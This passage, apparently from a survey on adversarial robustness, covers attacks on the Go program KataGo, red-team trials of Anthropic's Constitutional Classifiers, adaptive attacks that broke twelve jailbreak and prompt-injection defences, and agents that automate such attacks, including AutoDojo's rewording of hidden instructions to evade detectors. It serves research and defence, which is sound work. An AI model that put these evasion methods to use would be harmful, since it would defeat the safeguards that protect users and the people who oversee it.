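| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

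(Wang and colleagues put the first adversary's cost at 14% of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo's training cost.)

The 467% is weak evidence that the transformer is robust, because the team had trained it for only 563 GPU-days and most of its adversary's 2,632 GPU-days came from training the original ring adversary. That training took 2,223 GPU-days, and adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 409 more.

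The defences made attacks harder. A new adversary with 5% as much training as the program that had gone through nine rounds won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. In each round, the defender also quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

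Almost every successful adversary used some form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size, position and contents, but a human amateur could defend against all of them in the same way. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. One adversary found a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones in a way that revived a dead group. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

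None of these attacks was unforeseen by the definition used for images, because the rules of Go specify every move an opponent may make. Knowing the full set of allowed inputs didn't help the defender, because the set is far too large to search and a program that plays only against itself explores little of it. Image networks trained with FGSM had the same problem with PGD.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later combined the two kinds of network and tested the design against the ring adversary. According to Tseng and colleagues, the combined network is more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still vulnerable. They suggest training against a larger variety of opponents, or letting the program update while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

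### Why attacks on language models are harder to score

The result of a game shows whether an attack on a Go program worked, but when someone tries to get a language model to produce harmful text, a judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues explain why relying on such judgments makes progress difficult to measure.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing useful. If an attack fools the judge as well as the model, it counts as a failure. A defender could also get a perfect score by using the same judge as a filter and blocking whatever it flags, even if the judge was inaccurate. Human judges don't fully solve the problem either, since non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

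It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. At the other extreme, some researchers let attackers retrain the model. Nobody studies that case for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain one could easily make it fail. But an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model doesn't care whether the model still works well for other tasks.

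Automatic search for attacks works less well on text than on images, because gradients can guide small changes to pixel values but are less useful for replacing one word with another. Rando and colleagues reported in early 2025 that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be testing a different system from the first.

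Some researchers disagree that the problem is harder for language models than for classifiers. They argue that a classifier must be able to give every answer in the right context, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in all contexts, which could be simpler. This argument is strongest when the forbidden outputs are few and well defined, as they are in the cases the most thorough trials have used.

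### People against a safeguarded chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, ran one such trial for *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The classifiers filter a user's prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the "constitution". Red-teamers received ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was $15,000. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

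That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the new filters and 86% without them.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration that had eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

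#### What a survived trial proves

If none of 183 people succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort. The later result of one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, or about 0.3%, is consistent with this limit, though the two trials tested different versions. A rate below 1.6% could still mean up to about 160 successes among 10,000 people. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy, it hardly matters how many people could have found it themselves.

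Participants in the first trial also spent only about 16 hours each on average, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against a team that works for months or an attacker who stands to gain much more than the prize. The result applies only to the version of the system tested, the questions used and the access participants had.

Years of ordinary use are even weaker evidence of robustness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. But they were trying to improve their Go and had little reason to look for an absurd way to win.

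If a system survives a trial, the result gives a rough lower bound on the cost of an attack, which is useful if the defender knows what attackers are willing to spend. A successful attack conclusively refutes any claim that the system can't fail, but it doesn't show how often the system will fail in practice. In the demonstration, fewer than 2% of participants got through all eight questions.

Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A filter that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Both earlier trials involved more hours, so the hours alone do not make this result stronger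 evidence, but the system blocked much less legitimate use.

#### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

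The team used several kinds of automated search and more than 500 human participants, who competed for $20,000 in prizes and together defeated every defence they attacked. Earlier attack success rates were low mainly because the tests were weak. Researchers had used fixed lists of old attacks or search methods not tailored to the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen image-classifier defences that had appeared at leading conferences, even though each defence's designers had tried to test it with adaptive attacks. So an adaptive test by a defence's own designers isn't enough. One reason to hold an open trial is that its attackers gain from finding a flaw.

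### Attacks found by AI agents

Skilled attackers are scarce, so most published defences never undergo a trial of this kind. AI agents could change that if they can break defences unaided. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether they can. The agent receives a published defence for image classifiers, with its code, and must produce adversarial images that defeat it.

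The agent that did best on simplified versions of the defences, written as exercises with clean code, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences, whose research code is often long and untidy. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. These results are for models from early 2025. Agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so current agents could probably break many more defences.

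*AutoDojo* (2026) automates prompt injection attacks by rewording hidden instructions, keeping their meaning, until a version gets past the defence in place. Training a detector on these rewordings would make it more robust to varied attacks, according to the paper, but the program can then run again against the new detector. As with KataGo, learning to stop one attacker doesn't stop the next, but here finding the next attack doesn't take months of human work.

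The defences that held up best against it, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the details of an action rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent that pays bills might accept an account number only from its user's records. A hidden instruction on a web page could still mislead the model, but it couldn't supply a different account.

This resembles the way other parts of a product can keep a model's mistake from causing harm, and it needs no list of possible attacks. Someone must decide in advance which sources each action may use, which is easier for payments than for an open-ended task such as research. The evidence is also less certain for the defences that held than for those that failed. *AutoDojo* reports only one run of each test because of the expense. One successful run shows that an attack is possible, but an attack that failed once might have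 succeeded on a second run.
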